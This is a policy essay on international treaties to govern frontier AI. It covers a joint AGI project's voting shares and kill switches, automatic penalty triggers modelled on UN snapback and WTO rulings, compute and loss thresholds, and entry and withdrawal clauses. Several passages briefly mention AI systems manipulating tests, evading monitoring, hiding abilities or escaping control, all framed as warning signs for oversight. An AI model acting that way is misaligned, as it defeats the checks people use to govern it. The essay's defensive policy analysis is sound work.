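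In a note to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill accepts that the United States might reject shared kill switches. He mentions an alternative, suggested by Lukas Finnveden, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would be more likely to agree to this, but it is much weaker. If ownership followed location, the other founders could destroy half of the chips. The United States would keep the other half, which, given the planned size of the project, could still be more than any company would otherwise have used.

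The American experts whose report Baruch adapted in 1946 wanted instead to spread nuclear plants among countries in a "strategic balance", so that no state would be far ahead if the international authority collapsed. Putting half of an AI project in one country does not achieve this. A limit of one third would come closer, though it would probably raise costs, because electricity is generally cheaper in the United States than in other likely founding countries.

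MacAskill would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that opening them took the agreement of two thirds. One method he suggests is Shamir's secret sharing, which in practice would divide the encryption key. To require six founders out of nine, the project would choose random numbers a₁ to a₅ and form

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

where s is the key and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number. The first founder receives the value f(1), the second f(2), and so on. Any six values are enough to calculate s. With only five, every possible key remains equally likely, so the United States and four allies would learn nothing by combining theirs.

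This protects weights in storage, but the project has to decrypt them to run the model, and a host that seized a working data centre could try to copy them from the chips' memory. To prevent that, the weights would need to stay inside tamper-proof hardware whenever the model was running. Even then, the company that trained the model would know how to train another, and all three companies that MacAskill suggests have major operations in the United States.

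### Would the project restrain American dominance or legalise it?

The main argument for giving the United States so much power is that it might otherwise refuse to join. The project offers it shared costs, foreign researchers and first claim on advanced chips. Intelsat shows that a country with a large technological lead will sometimes share a project even when its allies have not forced it to. But the American government wanted an international success in the 1960s, whereas in 2026 it has rejected global governance of AI.

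MacAskill argues that American leaders would be more willing to compromise if they expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, but he thinks they probably will not expect one. He has also become more hesitant about a joint project, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems do what their developers intend.

The project's terms make it easy to argue against. MacAskill acknowledges that it would entrench American dominance and that its founders would not represent most of the world's population. Other countries would lose AI-related trade if they trained large models without permission, while the United States could probably give itself permission. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was less one-sided, since it recognised five privileged states.

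Whether this is worse than having no treaty depends on what would happen otherwise. If the American government were about to build AGI alone, the project would be an improvement, because it would give eight other countries a say in what values the system had and when anyone could use it. If several companies in different countries would otherwise compete under regulation, the project would concentrate power that is now more widely spread. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* raises the possibility that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. If that happened, the eight smaller founders would have joined a government in which one member held most of the votes.

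MacAskill expects a coalition to resist dictatorship better than a single democracy, because each member fears the others and will demand safeguards. That seems right if the members can see what the project is doing. He also wants to keep the AI from being loyal to any one country or person, but a rule against this would be hard to enforce if one company's staff did all the training. So each founding member should be able to place its own engineers inside the project, with full access to the training data and tests.

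The terms would formally be temporary, as Intelsat's first terms were. Members would negotiate permanent arrangements by 2045 or within five years of creating AGI, whichever came first. But Intelsat's members expected American dominance to fade, while a country that controlled AGI might become much stronger during those five years. A lower American share should therefore take effect on a fixed date early in the project, without a further vote.

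### What China would be offered

China could remain outside in good standing or buy a stake. As an outsider, it would receive about 0.9% of the equity, mostly because of its population. If it joined and bought all of the 23% available to investors, it would have about 24% of the votes, well short of the third needed to block a major decision. It would host none of the project's data centres and have no kill switch or share of the encryption key. In return, it would have to give up its own large training runs.

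Chinese leaders would probably see this as a demand to stop while the United States kept control, much as Stalin saw the Baruch Plan. MacAskill lists the risk of a race or even a conflict with China as a disadvantage of his project compared with one led by the UN. A project without China could bind the United States to its allies, but it would not bind the two leading AI powers to the same rules.

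A more equal version might give the United States and China 30% of the votes each and place no more than a third of the computing capacity in either country. Neither could then block a two-thirds majority alone, although together they could pass any decision that needs only a simple majority. Secrecy would be a greater difficulty. Forethought's study of Intelsat suggests giving a small group of founders full access to the technology and later members less, but neither the United States nor China would accept less access than the other. Both would have to be founders and work side by side on systems with military uses, which neither seems close to accepting.

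### A joint project without the leader

If the United States refused to join, the eight remaining founders would have to replace its money as well as its chips and researchers. MacAskill projects that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. With the United States in the project, the eight would supply 15% of the investment, or $150 billion for that run. Without the United States or new partners, they would have to pay the full $1 trillion.

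European governments considered threatening to build a rival to Intelsat in the 1960s, but gave up because they lacked the technology. France, Germany, Spain and Britain had more success with Airbus, which they supported as a competitor to Boeing. It now has more than half of the market for jet airliners, though it took about three decades to overtake Boeing. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but that together they can preserve some technological independence.

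For middle powers, preserving independence is a more realistic aim than reaching the frontier first. The Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* suggests other roles for them, including testing models independently and verifying agreements as neutral parties. A joint project could develop the tools for both, and its members could use its models in services they did not want to buy from either leading power. The project should not forbid its members to train large models outside it while the United States and China remain free to train their own, because the ban would restrain only countries that are already behind.

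The project would also need different voting rules. Without the American 52%, only 48 percentage points of equity would be left. If China then bought all the investors' share, it would have almost half the votes and a veto over every major decision. Limiting each member to 30% of the votes that count would prevent this, and the limit should be in the treaty before the first shares go on sale.

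## Writing consequences that take effect without a vote

Whether states share one AI project or keep their own developers, the strongest party gets a chance to block any penalty that needs a new vote. Drafters can remove that vote with an automatic trigger, a clause that imposes a consequence when a defined event occurs, without a further decision. One example is the rule that locks a chip when its update expires.

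A trigger has four parts: the event, who certifies it, the consequence, and how the consequence is lifted. When drafters remove discretion from one part, governments tend to regain it in another. For instance, if a failed test automatically stops a developer's work, everyone has a reason to fight over the test. Two existing triggers have taken effect against the wishes of great powers, but in both cases those powers later withheld their agreement from a supporting decision that still required it.

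| | UN sanctions on Iran | World Trade Organization rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Significant non-performance" of the 2015 nuclear deal | Breach of a trade agreement |
| Who certifies it | Any state in the deal, by complaining | A panel, then an appeal body |
| Consequence | Old sanctions return after 30 days | The winner may retaliate, usually with tariffs |
| What lifts it | A new Security Council resolution, open to veto | Compliance or a settlement |
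| Where discretion came back | The committee and experts overseeing the sanctions | Appointments to the appeal body |

### How snapback avoided the veto

The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously on July 20, 2015, as Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* records. It lifted UN sanctions on Iran in support of a nuclear deal between Iran, six other powers and the European Union. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, and knew that Russia or China could veto new ones. The resolution therefore contained a clause, known as snapback, that reversed the question put to the vote:

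1. A state in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it believes is significant non-performance. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within 10 days, the Council's president must propose one.
3. The Council votes on that resolution before the 30 days end.
4. Unless the resolution passes, the old sanctions apply again.

Britain, France or the United States could each restore the sanctions on Iran single-handedly by vetoing any resolution to keep them lifted. Russia and China could not prevent this, because a veto cannot pass a resolution.

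France, Germany and Britain complained on August 28, 2025, seven weeks before the clause was due to expire. On September 19 only four Council members, Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria, voted to keep the sanctions lifted. Doing so required nine votes, so no permanent member had to use its veto. A week later the Council rejected a Russian-Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until April 18, 2026, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). The sanctions returned on September 28.

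The clause left room to argue about who could complain, and how. In a letter circulated by the UN (2020), the United States claimed a "fixed right to initiate snapback" because the resolution named it as a participant, although it had left the deal two years earlier. Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members disagreed, and the sanctions stayed lifted. In 2025 the objection, made in another letter circulated by the UN (2025), was that a complaint had to go through the deal's own dispute procedure first. The wording favours the three European states, since it requires only a notification of what the complaining state believes. But an AI treaty should state whether a complainant must take any other steps first, and whether a state that has left can still complain.

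### What happened to the sanctions afterwards

Russia and China maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on October 18, 2025, and that the Council has finished with the Iranian nuclear question. The European states reply that only the paragraphs suspending the sanctions expired, as Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) explains. The dispute has disabled much of the enforcement machinery. The Council's sanctions committee formally exists again, but in September 2026 it had no chair and no expert panel, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

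The committee approves its reports by consensus. When the United States tried to present one in March 2026, Russia and China objected, according to Security Council Report. The dispute also delayed the choice of leaders for the Council's other committees. By August, the ten elected members and five incoming ones were calling it the longest such delay in the Council's history (The National, *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock*, 2026). In September, a veto blocked the renewal of the expert panel, which ended independent monitoring of the sanctions (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026).

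Many states have applied the sanctions anyway. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Turkey restored measures within days. In March 2026 France told the Council that countries from several regions were sending the committee notifications and requests for exemptions, according to a UN transcript. Russia and China refuse to take part, and the American ambassador accused Russia of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January, according to VOA, the American government's broadcaster. The sanctions held only where governments enforced them under their own laws rather than relying on a shared committee. Parties to an AI treaty should therefore pass laws in advance that stop chip sales to an offender once the trigger operates, without waiting for a committee.

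Another defect of the clause was that it could penalize only Iran, though its drafters probably saw this as an advantage. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, Iran could complain to the Council, but that would have led to UN sanctions on Iran. An AI treaty needs a trigger that imposes the same consequence on any party, including the states that wrote it.

Lifting the sanctions is also unequal, because it would take a new resolution that any permanent member could veto. The accusers can therefore keep the penalty in place even if Iran satisfies the inspectors. An AI penalty would be fairer if it ended when inspectors certified that the state had corrected the breach, unless a majority voted within 30 days to continue it.

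### How reverse consensus bound the United States

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has a trigger that applies equally to all its members. Under the trade rules before 1995, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since then, the WTO has adopted each ruling automatically unless every member agrees to reject it, including the winner, which has no reason to agree. This is reverse consensus, an extreme form of reverse voting. Under a similar rule, the WTO authorises the winner to retaliate if the loser doesn't comply.

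The system changed American policy. In December 2003 President Bush lifted tariffs on steel after the WTO had ruled against them and the European Union had prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Antigua and Barbuda also won a case, against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 arbitrators allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year, but the United States did not comply. The right to retaliate was automatic, but its value depended on the size of the winner's economy. In an AI treaty, all the parties should apply the consequence together, so that a leading AI power faces the same penalty whether Kenya or Japan reports the breach.

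### How the United States disabled appeals

A losing state can appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which should have seven members and needs three to hear a case. Rulings pass by reverse consensus, but appointments need ordinary consensus, so any WTO member can block them. The United States began blocking them in 2017, and by December 11, 2019 the Appellate Body had too few members to hear a case. Howse points out in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy.

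Members cannot adopt a ruling while an appeal is pending. *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (USTR, 2026) says the "negative consensus" rule would apply to one pending ruling unless either side appealed first. A losing state can therefore keep a ruling from ever taking effect by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. The United States did this at a meeting on February 24, 2026, when it appealed a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act. At the same meeting, it blocked new appointments to that body for the 95th time, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

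On November 24, Colombia proposed appointments for the 102nd time on behalf of 132 members, and the United States again refused, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs. That objection can only delay the case, because a second request succeeds unless every member opposes it. But if Brazil wins, the United States can appeal and leave the ruling unresolved. Some members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States is not one of them.

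American officials justify the blockage by saying that the Appellate Body invented obligations its members had never accepted, and they have listed 56 examples. The method is hard to defend, but the complaint identifies a real weakness: reverse consensus gave governments almost no way to overrule judges they thought mistaken. An AI treaty could let three quarters of the parties set aside a ruling. It should also provide that:

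- judges and inspectors stay in office until their successors arrive;
- a ruling stands if the appeal body cannot hear the case within 60 days;
- last year's budget continues if the parties cannot agree on a new one.

Each of these defaults keeps the trigger working when a leading power refuses to cooperate.

### What could trigger a pause in AI development

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. For development above a compute threshold, the treaty would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China to take part.

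The first step is automatic, but the second depends on a judgement. An institute employed by the American or Chinese government would find it hard to stop its own country's best model. Setting the level of risk in advance would help, but somebody would still have to estimate each model's risk.

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes an earlier trigger, because waiting until a model can copy itself or escape control may be too late. The two countries would agree on warning signs, including rapid growth in the research AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, unusual increases in computing, and practices that leave humans less able to see what AI systems are doing. If the signs showed danger approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of development would slow or stop.

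The early brake is a good idea, but words like "rapid" and "unusual" would let each government insist that its own growth was normal, so drafters would need to use numbers. Anthropic has published measurements of how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents and how it allocates compute. A treaty could build on measurements like these if outsiders could repeat them at every frontier developer.

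### How a compute threshold ages

Compute is easier to measure than risk, but the same number of operations buys more capability every year. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If it improves by a factor g each year, a run of C operations t years from now matches a run today of

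C × gᵗ.

A threshold that starts at L would have to fall to L / gᵗ to keep the same effect. The table applies this formula over two years to the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft. The last column assumes chips that sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run today that a 10²⁴ run will match | Limit with the same effect as today's | Chips that reach the new limit in 30 days |
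|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 965 |
| Threefold | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 107 |
| Sixfold | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²² | 27 |
| Sixtyfold | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | 1 |

The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* and is an outlier. A commenter objected that it relies on models whose developers used far more compute than necessary.

Even if the sixfold estimate is right, lowering the threshold cannot solve the problem of finding the chips. Inspectors might find 965 chips, but they could miss 27, which would fit in an office. A compute trigger therefore delays the problem but does not work indefinitely.

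The amount of time is disputed. Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. A reply pointed out that the strongest models probably used more. If a dangerous model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and methods became three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10²⁶. The correction is fair, but if efficiency grows sixfold a year, it triples in about seven months.

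The treaty should therefore lower its threshold automatically. A cut of 36% every quarter would match sixfold annual growth in efficiency, and the parties could require a two-thirds vote to postpone a cut. If efficiency grew only threefold a year, the threshold would be four times too strict after two years, but without scheduled cuts it would be nine times too loose.

### Measuring capability directly

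A trigger based on what a model can do doesn't age in this way. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text. Developers would agree not to train models below a common loss limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

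Davidmanheim objected that the usual loss figures can't be compared between companies, because loss is averaged per token and Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 700. A developer that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens reports 0.70, and one that splits it into 1,250 reports 0.56. Averaging over characters instead would solve this.

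Reinforcement learning is harder to deal with, because loss does not reflect it. Lorica noted in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also fears that such a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, where he sees a greater risk that models will learn unintended behaviour. He would also track the finished model's capability, ability to evade monitoring and contribution to AI research.

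Any such measure needs a certifier who can act quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A model 0.02 above a limit would reach it in 11 months at the old rate but in seven weeks at the new one, so a treaty body that met twice a year could easily miss the moment it did.

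### Gamed tests, false alarms and disputed results

Developers could get around a loss limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately silly example: a very capable model that never writes the letter Z would have an infinitely bad loss. Auditors would notice that trick, but developers might also change the training objective or data for legitimate reasons, which could have a similar effect. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to give the model extra training that brings out hidden abilities.

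Open Philanthropy warned that commitments to act when AI reaches a certain dangerous capability depend on accurate tests, and that these tests were not on track. Developers also need tests hard enough to show that a model is still below a danger level, and *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that few remain. According to Tillman (2026) in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, some models keep improving when they get more computing time per task than they ever had in training. A laboratory with a small computing budget might therefore pass a model that a government with 100,000 chips could make dangerous. The treaty should set the same large computing budget for every laboratory's tests.

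False alarms are inevitable if dangerous models are rare. Suppose developers submit 40 models a year, of which two are dangerous, and a test is right 95% of the time. On average, it would correctly stop 1.9 models a year and wrongly stop another 1.9. Requiring two of three independent laboratories to agree would reduce the false alarms to about one every three and a half years, while catching nearly all the dangerous models. Laboratories that used the same questions would tend to make the same mistakes, so each should write its own.

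Experts may still disagree in good faith about what the test results mean. After studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, METR reported that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted supported several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain. The consequence should therefore become more severe as evidence accumulates. One adverse result could stop work on that model for 30 days while the other laboratories finished their tests, and a second could extend the pause until the developer fixed the problem. An appeal should not suspend the pause, or a leading AI power could appeal to avoid it, as the United States does with WTO rulings. If a state refused the tests, the treaty should count that as an adverse result.

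A pause is also hard to lift safely. Larsen and colleagues warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods during a limit, then use them all at once when it ended. Limits should rise in small steps, with new tests after each one. Dean and Larsen suggest restricting the research itself by capping the share of compute a company uses to improve AI. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. But if every company kept to 15%, one with ten times as many chips could do ten times as much research, so the cap would preserve the leader's advantage.

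### Triggers that reach a state outside the treaty

Most of these triggers would not work on a state that never joined, because nobody could test its unreleased models or audit its training runs. Snapback could apply to Iran because the Security Council can bind every UN member, and because Russia and China had accepted the clause in 2015. The United States and China could each veto a resolution creating a similar mechanism for AI.

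The parties could still attach consequences to events they can observe themselves. If a developer in a state outside the treaty released a model that failed the treaty's tests, or if satellite images showed a new data centre there above a certain size, the parties' laws could automatically stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to that state. For this to work, the parties would need to control something the state could not easily buy elsewhere.

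A trigger can also release the parties from their own limits. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France agreed to restrict battleship guns to 14 inches, but the limit would rise to 16 inches if any signatory of an earlier naval treaty had not agreed to it by April 1937. Japan refused, and the limit rose without a vote. The clause stopped the parties from falling further behind but did not restrain Japan, which was secretly planning battleships with 18-inch guns. Relaxing AI limits in the same way could restart the race the treaty was meant to stop, so each relaxation should require evidence of what the outsider has built.

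## Setting the terms of entry, reservation and withdrawal

Automatic penalties bind nobody until the treaty takes effect, and a party can avoid them by withdrawing in time. Negotiators often postpone the clauses on joining and withdrawing until the end. In the test ban talks, most diplomats assumed that the entry-into-force rule would be easy to settle once they had agreed on everything else, according to the Acronym Institute. The dispute over that rule has kept the treaty out of force for thirty years.

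### Naming the states that must ratify

If a treaty can enter into force only after certain states ratify it, any one of those states can delay it indefinitely. Dropping that requirement, however, means the treaty may take effect without the countries that train the most dangerous models.

The test ban negotiators took the first risk. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt wanted all eight states thought capable of a nuclear test to join before the treaty took effect: the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. Naming only those eight would have been too blunt, so the negotiators looked for a broader criterion that would include them. They settled on members of the Geneva disarmament conference that had nuclear reactors, which produced a list of 44 states. India protested that the rule affected its "sovereign right to decide" and has never signed.

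By September 2026, 188 states had signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. But the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. The CTBT Article XIV Conference's *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025) lists the nine as the United States, China, Russia, Egypt, Iran, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, so a long wait also gives governments time to change their minds.

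In June 1996, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman of the talks, had proposed that ratification by every state on a list be required for the first five years only. After that, the treaty would have started automatically if 75 states had ratified, unless one of those states asked for a conference, where two thirds could decide to go ahead. A state that had ratified but opposed an early start could defer its own membership until every listed state had joined. Russia and Britain rejected the idea. The final text provides only for a conference to discuss, by consensus, how to speed up ratification, and some delegates dismissed it as a "handwringing conference". Under Ramaker's rule, the treaty would probably have started in the early 2000s.

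### Counting states or counting chips

Ratification by a set number of states is the easiest condition for entry into force to meet. The Chemical Weapons Convention required ratification by any 65 states. An AI treaty with the same rule could take effect even if none of those 65 had a frontier developer.

A share of the dangerous activity is a better threshold for entry into force, but it can accidentally give one country a veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed ratification by 55 states, including developed countries that together accounted for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had 36% and Russia 17%. When the United States refused to ratify in 2001, the other developed countries had 64% with Russia but only 47% without it, so the treaty could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified in late 2004, after the European Union had agreed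 terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

The veto formula for votes also applies to entry into force. A treaty can start without a state that has s% of the world's AI chips only if the threshold is no higher than (100 − s)%. Suppose the United States has 55% of the chips, China 15% and everyone else 30%. If all the other states ratify, the treaty can start without the United States only if the threshold is 45% or lower, and without China only if it is 85% or lower.

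| Condition for starting | Only the United States refuses | Only China refuses | Both refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both leading powers | Does not start | Does not start | Does not start |
| Any 65 states | Starts with 45% of chips | Starts with 85% | Starts with 30% |
| States with 60% of chips | Does not start | Starts with 85% | Does not start |
| States with 40% of chips | Starts with 45% | Starts with 85% | Does not start |

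A 60% threshold would give the United States a veto without naming it in the treaty. At 40%, China would gain a veto if the United States refused to join, much as Russia gained one over the Kyoto Protocol after the United States rejected it. The drafters should also list each state's share in an annex, as of a fixed date. Otherwise governments could delay the treaty by arguing over whether a chip counts toward the country where it is installed or the country whose company owns it.

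### Starting before the treaty is in force

Under provisional application, states begin to follow a treaty before it formally takes effect. Governments applied the GATT, the world's main trade agreement, this way from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. But the arrangement let members keep existing laws that conflicted with much of the agreement, so some American trade protections remained exempt for decades.

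A treaty can bind a state that applies it only provisionally. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty in 1994 and applied it provisionally until 2009, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos, but Russia has refused to pay. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can usually end provisional application by giving notice that it does not intend to join the treaty.

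Austria suggested that a simple majority of ratifying states could decide to apply the test ban provisionally. The Acronym Institute doubted that a body set up this way would have the authority to carry out on-site inspections. For AI, provisional application would suit a census of chips and tests of monitoring equipment, where a state that later dropped out would do little harm, but it is too fragile for a limit on training.

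A reasonable entry rule for an AI treaty would combine these ideas. The census would start provisionally when states signed. For the first 12 months, the limits could take effect only if both the United States and China had ratified. After that, the states that had ratified could vote by a two-thirds majority to start the limits without the missing power, if they had at least 30% of the chips. Ramaker's five years would be far too long for AI, but his deferral option is worth keeping because it would let China ratify early without the risk of having to stop while American developers continued.

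### Reservations

A reservation is a statement a state makes when joining a treaty to exclude or change the effect of a rule on itself. The Vienna Convention permits reservations unless the treaty forbids them or they defeat its purpose. They help attract members, since a government can accept most of a treaty while refusing one rule. In a security treaty, the refused rule could be the one that matters. If the United States joined an AI treaty with a reservation excluding its military data centres, its membership would be worth very little to China.

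In principle, other states can invoke a reservation against the state that made it, for example by refusing to let American inspectors into their own military data centres. This works badly with a joint inspectorate, which either has access to a site or does not. Smaller states with no such data centres would also have nothing to withhold.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all reservations to its articles and annexes, but allows reservations to its technical protocol that are compatible with the treaty's purpose. According to an American analysis posted by the Federation of American Scientists, the United States could not ratify the treaty if the Senate attached a forbidden reservation. The Senate took a tougher line on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a similar ban. It required the president to tell every other party that the Senate claimed a constitutional right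 to attach reservations despite the ban. President Clinton certified on April 25, 1997 that his government had done so.

Congress got much the same result without a reservation by passing the 1998 law that lets the president refuse inspections. A ban on reservations should therefore cover national laws and official interpretations that have the same effect. The treaty body could review each state's implementing law before its ratification counts. Reservations on minor matters, such as whether a state accepts the World Court's jurisdiction over disputes, do little damage and may bring in a few more members.

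### How states have left

A treaty without an exit clause is hard to leave lawfully. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* quotes the Vienna Convention's rule that a party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only if nobody foresaw it and it radically transforms the remaining obligations. The paper suggests this exception might apply if an outsider gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the parties.

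Most arms control treaties let a state leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The state must usually describe the events, but nobody can reject its explanation.

| Treaty | Notice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Two years, with no exit before the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty ended for everyone two years later |
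| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Three months | North Korea announced its exit in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Six months | The United States left in June 2002 |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Six months | The United States left in August 2019 |
| New START, 2010 | Three months | Nobody withdrew, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
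| Paris climate agreement, 2015 | One year, after an initial three years | The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026 |

When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, Russia had few ways to respond. It renounced START II, a treaty that had never taken effect and would have removed multiple warheads from land-based missiles. The United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles after accusing Russia since 2014 of building a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which was not a party, could build as many such missiles as it liked. Sixteen days after leaving, the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have prohibited, so it had clearly used the notice period to prepare.

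North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that it needed to give only one more day's notice. Many governments have never accepted this claim, and the parties have never formally settled whether North Korea is still a member. North Korea expelled the inspectors, extracted plutonium from about 8,000 fuel rods they had sealed, and tested a bomb in 2006. An AI treaty should state that a cancelled notice has no further effect and that a state remains answerable for breaches it committed before leaving.

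Some states have also tried in advance to make withdrawal easier. During the test ban talks, the United States proposed letting states withdraw easily after ten years, but dropped the proposal in January 1995 under heavy criticism. France, the United States, Britain and Russia then recorded their view that "supreme interests" could include the need to test a weapon whose safety or reliability was in doubt, which would let a state leave because of a problem in its own arsenal. A similar reading of an AI treaty might let the United States leave because its developers were losing money.

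### What the end of New START shows

New START could last ten years, with one extension of up to five. Russia suspended its participation in early 2023, although the treaty made no provision for this. Russia stopped sending data, and the United States did the same in response, according to FAS's *The Aftermath*. American officials judged that Russia had not breached the limits on a large scale, but that it may have slightly exceeded the limit on deployed warheads during 2024. Suspension gave Russia much of the benefit of withdrawing without the three months' notice that withdrawal required. An AI treaty should treat unauthorized suspension as a breach.

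In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year. President Trump called this a good idea but never formally answered, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did. Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. China has little reason to accept limits while it has just over 600 warheads and the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. The three presidents discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on November 19 without a breakthrough (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026).

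An expiry date lets any party block renewal by not replying. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends that an AI agreement end after five years unless the parties accept conditions for relaxing the limits or agree to a two-year extension. It would be safer to reverse the default, so that the limits continue unless two thirds of the parties vote to end them. The paper itself warns that developers who expect an agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to race.

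New START's end also shows why notice periods should depend on how quickly a state can break out of the limits. FAS estimates that the United States could load weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks, while adding warheads to its submarines would take many months. The United States and Russia could each nearly double their deployed arsenals by using all their spare capacity. The treaty had slowed such a breakout by limiting launchers in storage as well as those in service. AI developers could move faster, because they could switch chips from serving customers to training a model. Inspectors would need to keep monitoring those chips until the last day of the notice period.

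### When leaving pays

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when a leading power would be better off breaking or leaving an AI agreement. Two powers each get a value of 1 if both stay. If one defects, the other follows, and they race. There is a chance D that the race ends in a catastrophe worth 0 to both. Otherwise the first defector wins with probability W and gets a value of U, while the loser gets 0. Staying is rational when

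U × (1 − D) × W < 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that winning might be worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and that the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. If the agreement is worth 1 and W is the defector's chance of winning, then at a 10% chance of catastrophe, defecting has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × W, or 1.35W. Staying is therefore better if W is below about 0.74. A power that could gain only a small lead before the others noticed would have a W not far above 0.5.

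The same calculation applies to joining. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and U is still 1.5, it prefers an agreement only when D exceeds about 17%. At a D of 10%, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, so the other side could in theory persuade it to join with concessions that raised the agreement's value by a little over 8%.

The lowest D that keeps a state in the agreement is 1 − 1/(U × W):

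| Value of winning (U) | W = 0.6 | W = 0.8 | W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 58% | 67% |

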